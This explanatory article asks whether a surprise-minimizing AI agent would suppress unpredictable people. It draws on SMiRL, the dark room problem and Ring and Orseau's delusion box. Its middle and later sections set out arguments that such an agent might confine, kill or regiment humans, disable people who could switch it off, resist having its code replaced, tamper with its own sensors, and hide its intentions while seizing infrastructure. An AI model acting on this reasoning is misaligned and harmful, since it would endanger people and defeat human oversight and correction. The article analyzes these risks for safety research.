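# Would an agent that minimizes surprise suppress every source of disturbance?

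## What it means for an agent to minimize surprise

A surprise minimizer is an artificial agent whose objective is to keep its total surprise over time low. Surprise here is a measure of how improbable an event was according to the agent's own model of its world, so an agent with low surprise mostly encounters what it expects. In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) rewarded small agents only for keeping surprise low, and the agents learned to play simple video games and to keep simulated robots from falling over.

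Researchers disagree about what a far more capable surprise minimizer would do. Weather, animals, people and other machines change the world in ways that no agent can fully predict, so each can add to the agent's surprise for as long as it is around. Whether the agent would tolerate these sources of disturbance or get rid of them depends a good deal on how one defines its objective.

### Surprise and entropy

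A state is a description of the agent's situation at one moment. When a state s occurs, its surprise is −log p(s), where p(s) is the probability that the agent's model gave to s beforehand. If the logarithm has base 2, surprise is measured in bits. A state with probability 1 has no surprise, a state with probability one half has 1 bit, and a one-in-a-thousand state has about 10. The logarithm also makes surprise additive, so the surprise of two independent events together is the sum of their separate surprises. We can therefore speak of an agent's total surprise over an hour or a lifetime.

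Entropy is the average surprise under a correct model, and it measures how spread out the possible states are. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss, since either face brings 1 bit of surprise. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, heads brings only 0.15 bits and tails brings 3.32, so the entropy is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits. Tails is more surprising than it is with a fair coin, but it is rare enough that the average is about half as large.

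The qualifier "under a correct model" matters because someone who takes the biased coin for a fair one incurs 1 bit of surprise on every toss instead of an average of 0.47. The extra 0.53 bits come from the mistaken model, and they disappear once the person has watched the coin long enough to learn its bias. If the tosses are independent, further watching won't bring the average below 0.47. To get below that figure, the person has to change something, for instance by gluing the coin to the table or leaving the room. Most of the disagreement about surprise minimizers concerns this surprise that learning can't remove.

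### How SMiRL works

SMiRL stands for surprise minimizing reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. The designer usually writes a reward for some task, such as points in a game. Berseth and colleagues, inspired by a neuroscience theory called the free energy principle, replaced the task reward with a reward for familiarity.

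Training runs through many episodes, each of which serves as a separate life for the agent. Within an episode the method goes as follows.

1. The agent starts in some state, and its record of the episode contains that state alone. It fits a density model to the record, meaning a formula that assigns a probability to every possible state.
2. The agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, picks an action. Its inputs are the current state, the parameters of the density model and the number of steps so far.
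3. The environment moves to a new state s.
4. The agent receives the reward r = log p(s), which is simply the surprise with its sign reversed. The probability comes from the density model as it stood before s arrived.
5. The agent adds s to its record, refits the model so as to make the recorded states as probable as possible, and goes back to choosing an action.

When the episode ends, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy slightly so that it collects more total reward. The agent then starts the next episode with the updated policy and an empty record.

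The density model can be very crude. For the block-stacking game Tetris, Berseth and colleagues used a board of 4 by 10 cells and a model that treats each cell as a separate biased coin. The model stores the fraction of past states in which each cell was full. If a cell was full in one state out of ten, the surprise is 3.32 bits when it is full and 0.15 bits when it is empty, as with the coin above. The reward is minus the sum of these values over the whole board. For the simulated robots, the model instead stores an average and a spread for each joint angle and velocity. The reward falls as the robot departs from its average posture and as the spread widens, so the robot does best by keeping to a narrow range of habits.

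The policy needs access to the model's parameters because the reward for a given state depends on what the agent has experienced before. A dark cellar is surprising after a morning in the sun, so it brings a low reward, but after a week underground it is unsurprising and brings a high one. If the policy received only the state as input, the reward would change for reasons the policy could not observe, and standard learning algorithms assume that the reward function stays fixed. When the policy also receives the model's current parameters, the reward becomes a fixed function of the policy's inputs. The policy can then also learn how its actions will change the model and therefore future rewards.

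These density models register how often states occur but ignore their order, a limitation that matters for the later argument. If a lamp switches on and off with perfect regularity, anyone who knows the pattern can predict it without error. A SMiRL agent still registers 1 bit of surprise per step, because its model records only that the lamp is on half the time. Berseth and colleagues make a related distinction when they contrast SMiRL, which learns to control the distribution of states, with methods that learn how the world behaves. An agent whose model predicted each state from the one before would register no surprise at the lamp. The formula −log p(s) does not specify which model supplies p, and an agent with a better model has less reason to interfere with the lamp.

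### Why the reward lowers entropy, and why the agent may wait for it

The average surprise under any model equals the entropy plus a penalty for the model's errors, and the penalty is never negative. (The coin showed this already: 1 bit was 0.47 of entropy plus 0.53 of error.) Berseth and colleagues apply this at every step of an episode and add up the results:

sum of H(s_t) ≤ sum of E[−log p(s_t)]

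Here H(s_t) is the entropy of the state at step t, and E is the average over possible episodes. The right-hand side is the negative of the expected total reward. So an agent that increases its expected total reward lowers an upper bound on the entropy of its states, and this bound equals the entropy when the model is accurate.

Strictly, this holds for a model chosen in advance. SMiRL refits its model to each life, so its reward measures steadiness within that life. Suppose an agent wakes each time in a random one of a hundred rooms that differ only in their numbers, and never leaves it. Its location is as spread out as possible across lives, but within any one life the agent soon has almost no surprise. The objective rewards the agent for settling, regardless of where.

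Since the agent maximizes a total, it can do well by accepting more surprise now in return for less later. Berseth and colleagues illustrate this with a cartoon of a robot standing outdoors in changeable weather. Building a shelter takes the robot through a series of unfamiliar, and therefore surprising, states, but life inside the finished shelter is much the same from one moment to the next. As an invented example, suppose there are four equally common kinds of weather, so that the robot's surprise outdoors is 2 bits per step, however long it stays there. If it has spent ten steps outdoors and then ten in the shelter, its model gives "indoors" a probability of one half, and the next step inside carries 1 bit of surprise. After ninety steps inside, the surprise is down to 0.15 bits, and it keeps falling as indoor states make up a larger share of the robot's experience.

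An agent can therefore make an unfamiliar place familiar by staying there. This reduces its total surprise only if enough time remains afterwards. A robot whose episode ended soon after the roof was finished would have had less surprise overall if it had stayed in the rain. The agent's horizon thus affects which projects are worth starting, and people worry about the large ones that take a long time to reduce surprise.

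### Stable and unstable environments

Whether minimizing surprise leads to interesting behaviour depends on the agent's environment. In a stable environment, such as an empty maze, the agent stays within a narrow range of states unless it takes coordinated action to leave. An unstable environment grows more disordered unless the agent acts to prevent it. Tetris is unstable because blocks keep falling whether or not the agent plays well.

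Berseth and colleagues suggest a way to tell unstable environments from stable ones. They compare three agents: one that acts at random, one that minimizes surprise and one that seeks novelty. In Tetris, the novelty-seeker's states had an estimated entropy only 1.5 above the random agent's, while the surprise minimizer's was 11.9 below it. Random play was already almost as disordered as novelty-seeking play, and creating order took skill. The Atari game Berzerk showed the reverse, with the novelty-seeker 17.2 above the random agent and the surprise minimizer only 2.9 below. The comparison measures disorder that the agent is able to reduce, so instability in this sense depends partly on what the agent can do. If no available action could calm a storm or keep it out, all three agents would have about the same entropy.

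In a stable environment, an agent can meet the objective by doing nothing. Berseth and colleagues acknowledge in an earlier draft that without outside disruption, "mere inaction would otherwise suffice". Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, count this as a basic restriction on the method, which in a quiet world leads to what the literature calls the dark room, a small unchanging place where an agent can sit and avoid surprise. Elaborate behaviour appears only when inaction doesn't keep things the same.

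In *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) built two small grid worlds. In one, a maze with a single exit and no moving objects, the surprise-minimizing agent learned to stand still. In the other, butterflies move at random. An agent with the same reward formula, which has no term for butterflies, learned to catch them because a free butterfly keeps producing new arrangements of the grid.

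The more familiar line of research does the opposite and maximizes entropy. In *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018) posed the problem of finding a policy that visits all possible states as evenly as it can. An agent that does not yet know its task can prepare by exploring everywhere, and *SEMDICE* (2025) uses this aim for pretraining so that the agent can later pick up even rare rewards quickly. In Hugessen and colleagues' formulation, the surprise-minimizing and surprise-maximizing rewards differ by a minus sign. In practice the two aims can be combined, because novelty-seeking methods usually measure novelty against everything the agent has ever experienced, whereas SMiRL measures surprise within a single episode. A designer can therefore use some novelty-seeking to help a surprise-minimizing agent find a better place to settle.

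### Four ways to deal with a disturbance

If a robot works in a yard where a dog wanders in and out, the dog is a source of disturbance. The robot can lower the surprise the dog causes in roughly four ways.

- **Avoid it.** The robot moves to a part of the yard where the dog never goes.
- **Shield against it.** The robot puts up a fence or shuts a door. The dog carries on as before on the other side.
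- **Learn to predict it.** The robot studies the dog until it knows that the dog comes at noon, heads for the shade and leaves when someone calls.
- **Suppress it.** The robot ties the dog up, trains it to lie still, or kills it.

Prediction reduces only the surprise that comes from the model's errors. It does not change the dog's behaviour, so whatever is random in that behaviour still produces surprise once the model is as good as it can be. The other three responses reduce the entropy itself, though avoidance and shielding do so only for the states that the agent's objective covers. If the objective covers only what the robot's sensors register, closing a door between the robot and the dog is enough. If it also covers the robot's estimate of things out of sight, the robot will still be uncertain about where the dog is.

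The boundaries between the four are not sharp. A robot might use the same fence to shield itself from the dog or to suppress the dog by penning it in. Observation and control can also both reduce uncertainty. In an example from *Information is Power* (2021), an agent must keep track of two moving particles that it can hardly watch at the same time, and it remains uncertain about each particle until it observes or controls it. If the agent only observes a particle, it has to look again later because the particle keeps moving, which is unnecessary once it has pinned the particle down.

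None of the agents described so far had much choice among these options. A Tetris player cannot leave the board, and a butterfly on a small grid is easy to catch but hard to predict. The dispute is about a strong surprise minimizer, one that plans far ahead, models the world accurately and has wide power to change it. Such an agent could carry out all four responses, and writers disagree about which it would choose when the source of disturbance is something like a city.

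Part of that disagreement depends on a more general thesis, which Bostrom (2012) named instrumental convergence in *The Superintelligent Will*. The thesis is that agents with many different final goals would find the same means useful, such as survival, resources and control. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that such means would help with many goals from the claim that agents will pursue them. The second claim is harder to establish because an agent may also care about what it would have to sacrifice.

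## The case that it would control or remove whatever it cannot predict

Many arguments about powerful AI treat people as obstacles to some other goal. For example, people matter to a paperclip-making machine only if they use up metal or might stop it. A surprise minimizer has a more direct reason to interfere with people, because their unpredictability adds to the surprise it is trying to reduce. The argument that it would control them has five premises.

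1. The agent gains from every lasting fall in the entropy of its world.
2. Free actors, meaning people, animals and machines that choose their own behaviour, are persistent sources of entropy.
3. A capable agent can stop, confine or steer them.
4. The agent pays for this once, and the saving recurs at every later step.
5. Some actors could switch the agent off or undo its arrangements. They threaten all its future savings, so they are worth controlling even when they are quiet.

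If all five hold, the agent has a reason to bring every free actor within its reach under control and to keep it there.

### What strength adds to each premise

A strong surprise minimizer already has an accurate model, so learning can remove almost none of the surprise it has left. This makes premise 1 pressing. An accurate model also covers more of the world. Rhinehart and colleagues point out in *Information is Power* that an agent has no incentive to control things its model leaves out. A robot that has never learned of the town over the hill has no uncertainty about it to reduce, but a strong agent would know about the town.

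For premise 2, Berseth and colleagues observe that agents in realistic settings constantly face unexpected events, some caused by natural forces and some by other agents. A more capable agent can predict more of these events. Suppose a woman crosses the robot's yard every day by one of eight routes. To a robot that has just arrived, the routes look equally likely and her choice carries 3 bits of surprise, but a robot that knows her errands might reduce this to 1 bit. Better models therefore remove some of the entropy that people seem to produce, but probably not all of it, since people react to what the agent does, have new ideas and build new machines. Other capable machines may be even harder to predict, because they could plan as well as the agent does.

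Premise 3 depends on how much power the agent has. Rhinehart and colleagues illustrate it with a cartoon of an agent that shares a field with a goat. While the agent is cutting down a tree, the goat wanders out of view, and the agent becomes uncertain where it is. The agent finds the goat and builds a fence around it, and later builds a house to keep out the weather. Fencing in a goat takes little power, but controlling a town in the same way would take something like the powers of a government.

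A long horizon matters most for premise 4. Suppose the woman's eight routes really are equally likely, and that fencing her out would put the robot through 500 bits' worth of unfamiliar states. If the robot's horizon is 100 days, the fence saves it 300 bits and isn't worth building. Over a year the fence saves 1,095 bits, and over a century nearly 110,000. (This ignores repairs, and it ignores anything the woman might do about the fence.)

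Small agents can learn to accept more surprise now in exchange for less later. Berseth and colleagues trained one in a maze game called HauntedHouse, where enemies pursue the agent but cannot enter a safe room on the far side. The doors on the way to that room move between episodes, so the agent has to search for them, which raises its surprise at first. The trained agent searched anyway and had much lower surprise later, although it learned to do this only after the researchers added a bonus for exploration. The result supports premise 4 but provides little evidence about suppression, because the agent escaped the enemies without changing them.

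Premise 5 is a case of instrumental convergence. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) examines this general idea by asking what an agent with randomly chosen final goals would probably do. Tarsney concludes that power is useful for most goals, but that an observer often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing what the agent wants. The instrumental convergence thesis is more predictive for agents that have a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, so it should be more informative about a strong surprise minimizer than about a weak one. However, philosophers such as Gallow and Thorstad doubt that anyone has shown that agents seek power by default.

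The part of premise 5 about switching the agent off depends on how the objective counts surprise. If it counts only the surprise the agent experiences, the count stops at shutdown. In a game like Tetris, the reward at each step is the logarithm of a probability, which is never above zero, so an agent that added up rewards until shutdown might prefer to be shut down early. The premise is stronger if the objective covers a fixed stretch of time whether or not the agent is running. The agent would then have a reason to stay on, because the world would drift back into disorder in its absence. People who could tear down its fences threaten it under either version, because it would still be running and would experience the surprise that followed.

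### Why people fall under the argument twice

People are sources of noise under premise 2 and possible interrupters under premise 5, and the second role may matter more. Suppose the agent's arrangements will save it 100,000 bits of surprise over the coming decades. A caretaker sits still all day, but each day there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that he will dismantle those arrangements. The agent's expected loss from him is about 100 bits a day, compared with 3 from the woman who keeps changing her route. An agent that did this calculation would control or remove the caretaker first, even though he has never surprised it.

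Even without hostility, the agent has the same kind of reason to control the caretaker as it has to reinforce a dam that might burst. It could also be indifferent to what people want, except as a clue to what they might do next.

*New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of a model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, describes a universe made up of regions that an agent can alter. In the model, powerful agents have incentives to reshape the regions that humans occupy unless the agents' goals place intrinsic value on the state of those regions. A surprise minimizer whose objective covers the whole world does value their state, but it wants nothing unexpected to happen there, which gives it a further reason to intervene.

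### Killing, confining and making people predictable

The agent could kill a person, which would end both their contribution to the entropy and any chance that they will interrupt the agent. It could instead confine them, which would leave them alive but narrow the range of things that can happen, and could keep them away from an off switch. It could also leave people free but make them easier to predict.

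Human societies already use timetables and traffic lights to make strangers' behaviour predictable, and most people welcome them. A surprise-minimizing agent with wide power could go further by imposing curfews, compulsory routines or a fixed place for everyone to live. It might also shape people's habits so that they did the same things each day without being required to.

Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, trained simulated agents to stabilize their partners' strategies. The learning agent meets a partner repeatedly and estimates the partner's strategy. The learner's reward combines a task reward with a penalty for the distance between its last two estimates, so it earns more when the partner's strategy stays stable.

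In Wang and colleagues' driving simulation, a fast car has to pass a slow one with a hazard ahead in the middle lane. If the fast car moves into the left lane early enough, the slow driver moves right the next time they meet. Otherwise the slow driver tries to cut the fast car off in the lane where the fast car last passed. The agent with the stability reward learned to move left early, which established a convention, and it was the only learner in the comparison that avoided all collisions. A SMiRL agent often failed to stabilize its partners consistently.

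This shows that an agent can make another agent more predictable just by influencing it. It doesn't show that an agent would prefer influence to removal, because the learners couldn't remove their partners and the researchers had written the rules by which those partners would settle. Wang and colleagues list stabilizing a human's strategy as future work, to help robots learn tasks faster.

Influence can also be harmful. Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), argues that the algorithms that choose what people see on social media do best by changing users' preferences to make them "more predictable". He suggests that it is easier to predict what people with extreme political views will click on, so an algorithm that maximizes clicks can get more of them by pushing users towards the extremes. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), a learning algorithm consistently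 learned to polarize simulated users with its early recommendations, which made its later recommendations succeed more reliably. That algorithm's objective was engagement, and predictability was only a means to it. Making users predictable would serve a surprise minimizer's objective directly, even if it did not increase engagement.

The five premises support control in general, but not killing in particular. The agent saves the same 3 bits a day whether the woman in the yard dies, moves behind a fence or takes the same path every morning. These forms of control differ in how much effort they take and how well they protect the agent from interruption. A caretaker with perfectly regular habits adds no noise, but he is still a threat if he switches the machine off every Friday. Killing him would be more final, though it could alarm other people and make them harder to predict. Tarsney likewise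 mentions "wiping us out or enslaving us" as alternative ways for a superintelligent agent to protect its power. People can worry about the argument without expecting extinction, since most would consider it a catastrophe if everyone lived by a machine's timetable.

### The warning by Rhinehart and colleagues

The plainest statement of the worry in the technical literature comes from Rhinehart and colleagues, who trained such agents to keep their picture of the world within a narrow range. In simulation, the agents learned to freeze moving objects and shoot monsters. In their closing discussion, the researchers give two examples of where it might be undesirable to deploy the method.

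The first is a group of robots that all have this kind of objective and share an environment. Each would probably learn to trap or disable the others to "collapse its uncertainty about them". Although their objectives are identical, each robot counts the others as part of its environment, which they keep changing. Premise 5 makes this worse, because a robot that expects the others to trap or disable it has a reason to act early, and the others can work this out too.

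The second is a robot that is deployed without safeguards among living things and "may learn to trap or destroy them". Rhinehart and colleagues make an exception for an agent that estimates it could better avoid future uncertainty by cooperating. For example, two robots could agree to keep to separate halves of a warehouse, so each would know roughly where the other was without having to disable it.

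The exception depends on a forecast, which can change. According to MIRI, agents in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model likewise trade and cooperate only while this gains them more than taking the resources by force or other means. An agent that cooperates with people because it is too weak to confine them might stop once it is stronger. But cooperation could last if people remain useful for keeping the world orderly.

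The warning is a conjecture about what would happen outside the laboratory. Rhinehart and colleagues didn't test their agents together or near anything alive. Their experiments do make the conjecture more plausible than theory alone would, because the agents sought out moving things and stopped them without being rewarded for any task. But the simulated particles couldn't resist or help one another, as living things might.

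### Power-seeking as free-energy minimization

Some writers have tried to show more generally that seeking power and minimizing surprise are the same activity. If they were right, the argument would need fewer premises, because an agent that minimized surprise would seek power by definition.

The argument usually starts from free energy, which is an upper limit on an agent's surprise. Active inference, a theory developed from this idea in neuroscience, describes agents as choosing the plan with the lowest expected free energy. In *Active Inference as a formalisation of instrumental convergence*, Leventov proposes measuring this over the agent's whole lifetime, which for a machine might have no end. Such an agent would keep improving its ability to plan further ahead and to carry out its plans, which Leventov equates with instrumental convergence. Leventov does not prove that the two are equivalent,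 and is unsure whether advanced AI systems have to be agents of this type.

Hallgren (2023), in *Power-Seeking = Minimising free energy*, illustrates the idea with a game of chess between Alice and Bob. Alice controls some of the variables that determine how the board will look, and Bob controls the rest. If Bob controls n yes-or-no variables in a given position, Alice has to allow for 2ⁿ new positions. Hallgren treats Alice's power as her ability to predict the board. Her power would be greatest if she could read Bob's mind, and it grows whenever she reduces the influence of his variables. The same applies to spectators who might disturb the game, because they and Bob are all part of Alice's environment. Hallgren concludes that seeking power amounts to minimizing the free energy of whatever lies outside the agent.

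The chess example doesn't support equating prediction with power, because Alice can read Bob's mind without reducing his influence. Suppose Bob has a forced checkmate in three moves and Alice knows exactly which moves he will play. She can predict the rest of the game but can't change the result. If she could stop Bob from making those moves, she would have a great deal of power, and this would be suppression in the ordinary sense. Calling both abilities "power" assumes an answer to the question of which one a surprise minimizer would choose.

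Hallgren opens the post by admitting that there are probably better ways to describe the idea. The post sketches an experiment but includes no derivation, and one commenter asked to see the mathematics for a simple case. Another objected that an agent needs energy to organize its surroundings, which limits how much it can control, and that agents that meet repeatedly often do better by cooperating.

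Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) offer a more formal version of this argument in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*. They study AIXI, an idealized agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its world and plans optimally, which no real computer could do. They argue that AIXI's planning is equivalent to minimizing expected free energy, and that it seeks power both as a direct result of reducing uncertainty and to gain later reward.

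The link depends on empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions determine what happens afterwards. Suppose an agent has eight buttons. If each one reliably lights a different lamp, its empowerment is 3 bits. If the lamps light at random, its empowerment is zero. It is also zero if every button lights the same lamp, because the choice makes no difference. But in that last case the outcome is perfectly predictable, which could satisfy an agent that minimizes surprise. Minimizing surprise requires only a predictable outcome, while high empowerment requires many possible outcomes that the agent can reliably choose among. An agent might still keep spare buttons in case of future trouble, which is the familiar instrumental argument for control.

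The derivation also has a gap where it introduces empowerment. Hayashi and Takahashi start from a measure of the mismatch between the probabilities of an ideal agent and those of a learning agent. This mismatch is zero whenever the two agree, even if neither agent can control anything. Empowerment appears only after they replace the measure with an approximation, split it in two and turn one part "upside down". They also assume unlimited computing power and report no experiments. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) makes the more cautious claim that maximizing empowerment and minimizing expected free energy are "closely related". That claim is compatible with an agent making its world predictable without acquiring power over anyone.

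### The premises in dispute

Most critics would accept that people are hard to predict and that a powerful enough machine could confine them. The dispute is mainly about two other points.

Premise 1 doesn't specify what the agent keeps predictable. "Its world" could mean the readings of its sensors, its beliefs at each moment or the whole course of events around it. The agent's behaviour also depends on what it measures error against. According to *Clarifying Value Alignment in Predictive Processing* (2022), an agent that minimizes error against a record of ordinary human behaviour acts like an average human, and average humans don't take over the world. If the designer measures error against some desired state of the world, the agent can have almost any goal, including a dangerous one.

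The other question is whether suppression would leave the agent with the least surprise. Premises 3 and 4 establish at most that controlling people could prevent more surprise than it causes. A strong agent could also shut its door, move somewhere quiet, study people more closely or reach an agreement with them. It would have a reason to suppress them only if these alternatives left it with more surprise in total than suppression would.

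## The case that it would hide or blind itself instead

The robot in the yard could cover its camera instead of building a fence. Suppose the sudden blackness is unfamiliar and causes 20 bits of surprise. After that, the robot expects a black picture, and the woman who used to cause 3 bits of surprise a day causes none. Over a year, the fence would have prevented 1,095 bits of surprise but added 500. Covering the camera prevents the same 1,095 bits and adds only 20. It also prevents surprise from the dog, the weather and anything else the camera might have picked up.

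Blinding itself works only if the agent's objective counts just what reaches its sensors. The easiest way for such an agent to avoid surprise is to stop looking, and it then has no obvious reason to interfere with anyone.

### The dark room problem

This idea comes from a debate among philosophers and psychologists about people. Predictive processing theories hold that the brain's main job is to minimize prediction error, the mismatch between what it expects to sense and what it does sense. Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, point out that a dark, soundproof, empty room should then satisfy our deepest motives, but most of us would find a few days in one unbearable. *The Problems with Prediction* sets out the objection step by step. If all action serves to minimize surprise, an ideal surprise minimizer would look for a place without any stimuli, where it would find no food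 and leave no offspring. Since real creatures don't behave like that, something else must drive their actions.

In *What do predictive coders want?* (2018), Klein rejects the reply that hunger would soon drive anyone out of a dark room, because hunger there is very easy to predict. Sun and Firestone quote his prediction for himself: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die". Another reply, that exploring the world now improves one's predictions later, gives little reason to explore to someone who never means to leave the room. It also makes it hard to explain why people ride rollercoasters and read poetry. Defenders of active inference mostly answer that people expect not to sit in dark rooms, so sitting in one would surprise them.

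Critics treat the dark room as an absurd result that counts against a theory of the brain, but it is much less absurd as a forecast about a machine. Natural selection works against animals that stay in the dark and starve, whereas an engineer can give a program any objective, including one that keeps it in the room. Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, call the room the "trivial solution" to minimizing prediction error, and a learning algorithm does not exclude trivial solutions.

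The prediction that the agent would hide is reassuring because sitting in a dark room takes little space and doesn't require anyone to obey the agent. Klein's example of the starving man also suggests that the agent might not resist its own decline, since a robot that knows its battery will run out on Thursday won't be surprised when it does.

However, an agent that retreats to a predictable state may still be active there. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) extends the problem to any AI agent that finds a highly rewarding state and tries to stay in it. Its example is a laundry robot that is rewarded for cleaning dirty clothes and soils clean ones so it can keep washing. A surprise minimizer could likewise settle into a fixed routine, which might use up other people's things.

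### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011) formalize the idea of self-blinding in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. Their agents closely resemble AIXI, an idealized planner that weighs every computable hypothesis about its world, and differ from one another only in their utility functions and how they weight the future.

The prediction-seeking agent earns 1 each time it correctly predicts its next input and 0 otherwise. It predicts the input that is most probable under its model, and it weights every step equally up to a fixed horizon. It closely resembles a surprise minimizer, since both do best when the next input is certain. If its inputs are tosses of the coin that lands heads nine times in ten, it always guesses heads and earns an average of 0.9 per toss, while a surprise minimizer with a correct model would average 0.47 bits of surprise per toss.

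Ring and Orseau then add a delusion box between the world and the agent's senses. The box is a function d that takes the observation from the world and returns the observation the agent receives. Each of the agent's actions has two parts, one that affects the world and one that is a program for the box. At first, d returns its input unchanged, but the agent can replace it with, for example, a program that always returns zero. The box represents any way a machine might tamper with its own inputs, such as covering a lens or rewriting the software that reads it.

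The argument that the prediction-seeker will use the box depends on how quickly the agent discovers it. Each wrong prediction rules out worlds that held at least half of the agent's remaining probability, so the agent makes about −log₂ p errors before settling on the true world, where p is the probability it gave that world at the start. Suppose, for example, that worlds containing a delusion box start with a combined probability of 1/8, and that the true world, specified in every detail, starts with 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The agent needs about 3 errors to become convinced that it has a box, but up to about 1,000 to learn how the world works. Once worlds with a box hold more than half of the remaining probability, the agent programs the box to output a predictable sequence, because observations from the world might cause errors.

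If this is right, the agent blinds itself while it still knows very little, so it never develops the accurate model of the world that a strong surprise minimizer needs. A strong one would have to arise some other way, for instance if a designer kept the box out of reach until the agent had learned about the world.

Ring and Orseau's agent is also harmless, but only in the sense that it has no reason to hurt anyone. While the box puts out zeros, the agent earns 1 per step whatever it does to the world outside, so it has no reason to be careful either. When two actions are equally good, their formula picks the one that comes first alphabetically.

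Ring and Orseau present most of this as "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems and proofs, and Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, agrees that the arguments are not complete proofs. Ring and Orseau also never compare the box with suppression in their argument about the prediction-seeker. An agent that had frozen everything around it could predict its inputs just as well as an agent receiving only zeros. The box looks better because it works at once and, in this first version of the model, nothing can take it away.

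Hibbard proposes to prevent self-delusion by defining an agent's utility over its learned model of the world instead of its raw observations. He gives the example of his dogs, which are out of sight but which he believes are resting in the kitchen. He cares about how they are, not about what he sees. An agent built this way gains nothing by deceiving its own senses. That is usually an improvement, but for a surprise minimizer it could make things worse. If the agent's goal is to make the dogs themselves predictable, covering its camera no longer helps, and it has a reason to go to the kitchen and control their behavior.

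### The agent that looks for surprises

Ring and Orseau contrast the prediction-seeker with a knowledge-seeking agent, which tries to rule out as many possible worlds as it can by some fixed time. It learns most when its expectations fail, so it looks for inputs that it can't predict. In the invented example, inputs from the box leave every world with a box possible, so they can't bring the total probability of the worlds still possible below 1/8. Observations of the real world could bring it down towards 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The knowledge-seeker therefore avoids constant use of the box, and Ring and Orseau suggest that it may be the best suited of their agents for building a general AI.

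Later work found a weakness in this agent. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that its resistance depends on the box being unable to generate random observations, and *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) notes that noise distracts it from learning which world it is in. *AIXIjs* (2017) demonstrated the problem in a grid world where a tile next to the agent's starting point gave off random signals. Two agents that sought entropy stopped exploring and watched the tile constantly, while an agent that valued only changes in its beliefs ignored the tile and explored normally. An agent that seeks surprise can therefore get stuck watching static, much as an agent that seeks predictability gets stuck watching a blank screen. In both cases, the designer rewarded a property of the input stream and the agent found an easy source of it.

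### When someone can break into the refuge

In the second half of the paper, Ring and Orseau put the agent's own code inside the world, where the environment can read and rewrite it. They define a survival agent, which earns 1 for every step on which its code is still the original and 0 otherwise. They then ask which of the other agents would behave the same way.

For the prediction-seeker, Ring and Orseau consider a simplified case with only two possible programs. Either the agent keeps its own code, or the environment replaces it with a "simpleton" that lets the world's output pass straight through the box. With its own code, the agent can keep making correct predictions indefinitely, but after the replacement it faces a complex and unfamiliar world, and most of its predictions fail for a long time. To make as many correct predictions as possible, it must therefore prevent the replacement.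 Ring and Orseau conclude that its best policy is similar to that of a survival agent.

Suppose the agent's horizon is 1,000 steps. If the box keeps running, the agent makes 1,000 correct predictions. If its code is replaced, it guesses right one time in ten and makes only 100 correct predictions. A one-in-ten chance that a technician will replace its code today therefore gives it an expected loss of 90 correct predictions. So the agent has a reason to prevent the replacement, even though it can't see the technician.

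Like the prediction-seeker, a surprise minimizer has reason to resist a replacement, because it would go from almost no surprise to a great deal. Shutdown would deprive the prediction-seeker of all its future reward, but a surprise minimizer that counts only the surprise it experiences would lose nothing. Such an agent might guard its box against tampering and still let someone shut it down.

However, an agent that can't see will have trouble guarding the box. To learn about threats, the prediction-seeker has to let in information from the world, which brings prediction errors, and the search may itself be dangerous. Ring and Orseau call this the agent's "cruel dilemma". In the example above, the agent makes 0.9 fewer correct predictions, on average, for each step it spends looking. If looking would remove the one-in-ten risk from the technician, up to 100 steps of it would be worthwhile.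 If the risk were one in a thousand, only one step would be. Ring and Orseau don't resolve the dilemma, and say only that the agent "may probably find the delusion box quite appealing".

The dilemma is hardest for an agent that knows little. Ring and Orseau's comparison with the survival agent concerns an optimal agent that already knows the true world when it chooses its actions, so it doesn't need to look around first. A strong surprise minimizer would be closer to that agent than a beginner would, because it would know more about where threats come from and make fewer prediction errors when it looked outside. A more capable agent is therefore less likely to rely only on hiding and blinding itself.

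The agent could also avoid most of the dilemma by choosing a program for the box that returns darkness at every step except when someone touches the lock. Ring and Orseau don't discuss such a filter, but their definition of the box allows it, because the program d can depend on what the world sends. If someone touched the lock at random about once in a thousand steps, the average surprise would be only about 0.01 bits per step. That is nearly as low as in a dark room, and the agent would still know when to act.

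### How an agent might keep its refuge safe

Researchers have drawn a similar distinction for wireheading, in which an agent stimulates its own reward mechanism instead of achieving its goals. According to AISafety.info, wireheading could be benign if the AI stopped doing anything, but not if a powerful AI acted to make sure nobody could interrupt it. By the same reasoning, a surprise minimizer that hides is harmless only if its hiding place needs no defence or the agent doesn't plan for threats to it. An agent that looked only a few seconds ahead, or whose model of the world left out its own hardware, would sit in the dark while someone walked up and unplugged it.

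Ring and Orseau suggest that an agent might first look for a safe state in the world and only then turn on the box. It could make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating with its environment. They list these options for the goal-seeking agent, which tries to reach a set goal as soon as possible, but not for the prediction-seeker. Extending the list to the prediction-seeker is a natural inference, since both agents have to replace what they see to use the box and both could do worse if someone altered them.

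Hiding may not be enough for an agent that needs outside supplies to keep running. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes this problem for an agent that has seized control of its own reward. The agent would still need electricity and replacement parts, and people who noticed the tampering might shut it down. It could therefore try to control much of human society and its infrastructure, and would hide its intentions until it had a workable plan. A surprise minimizer in a dark room would also need electricity if its objective gave it a reason to keep running.

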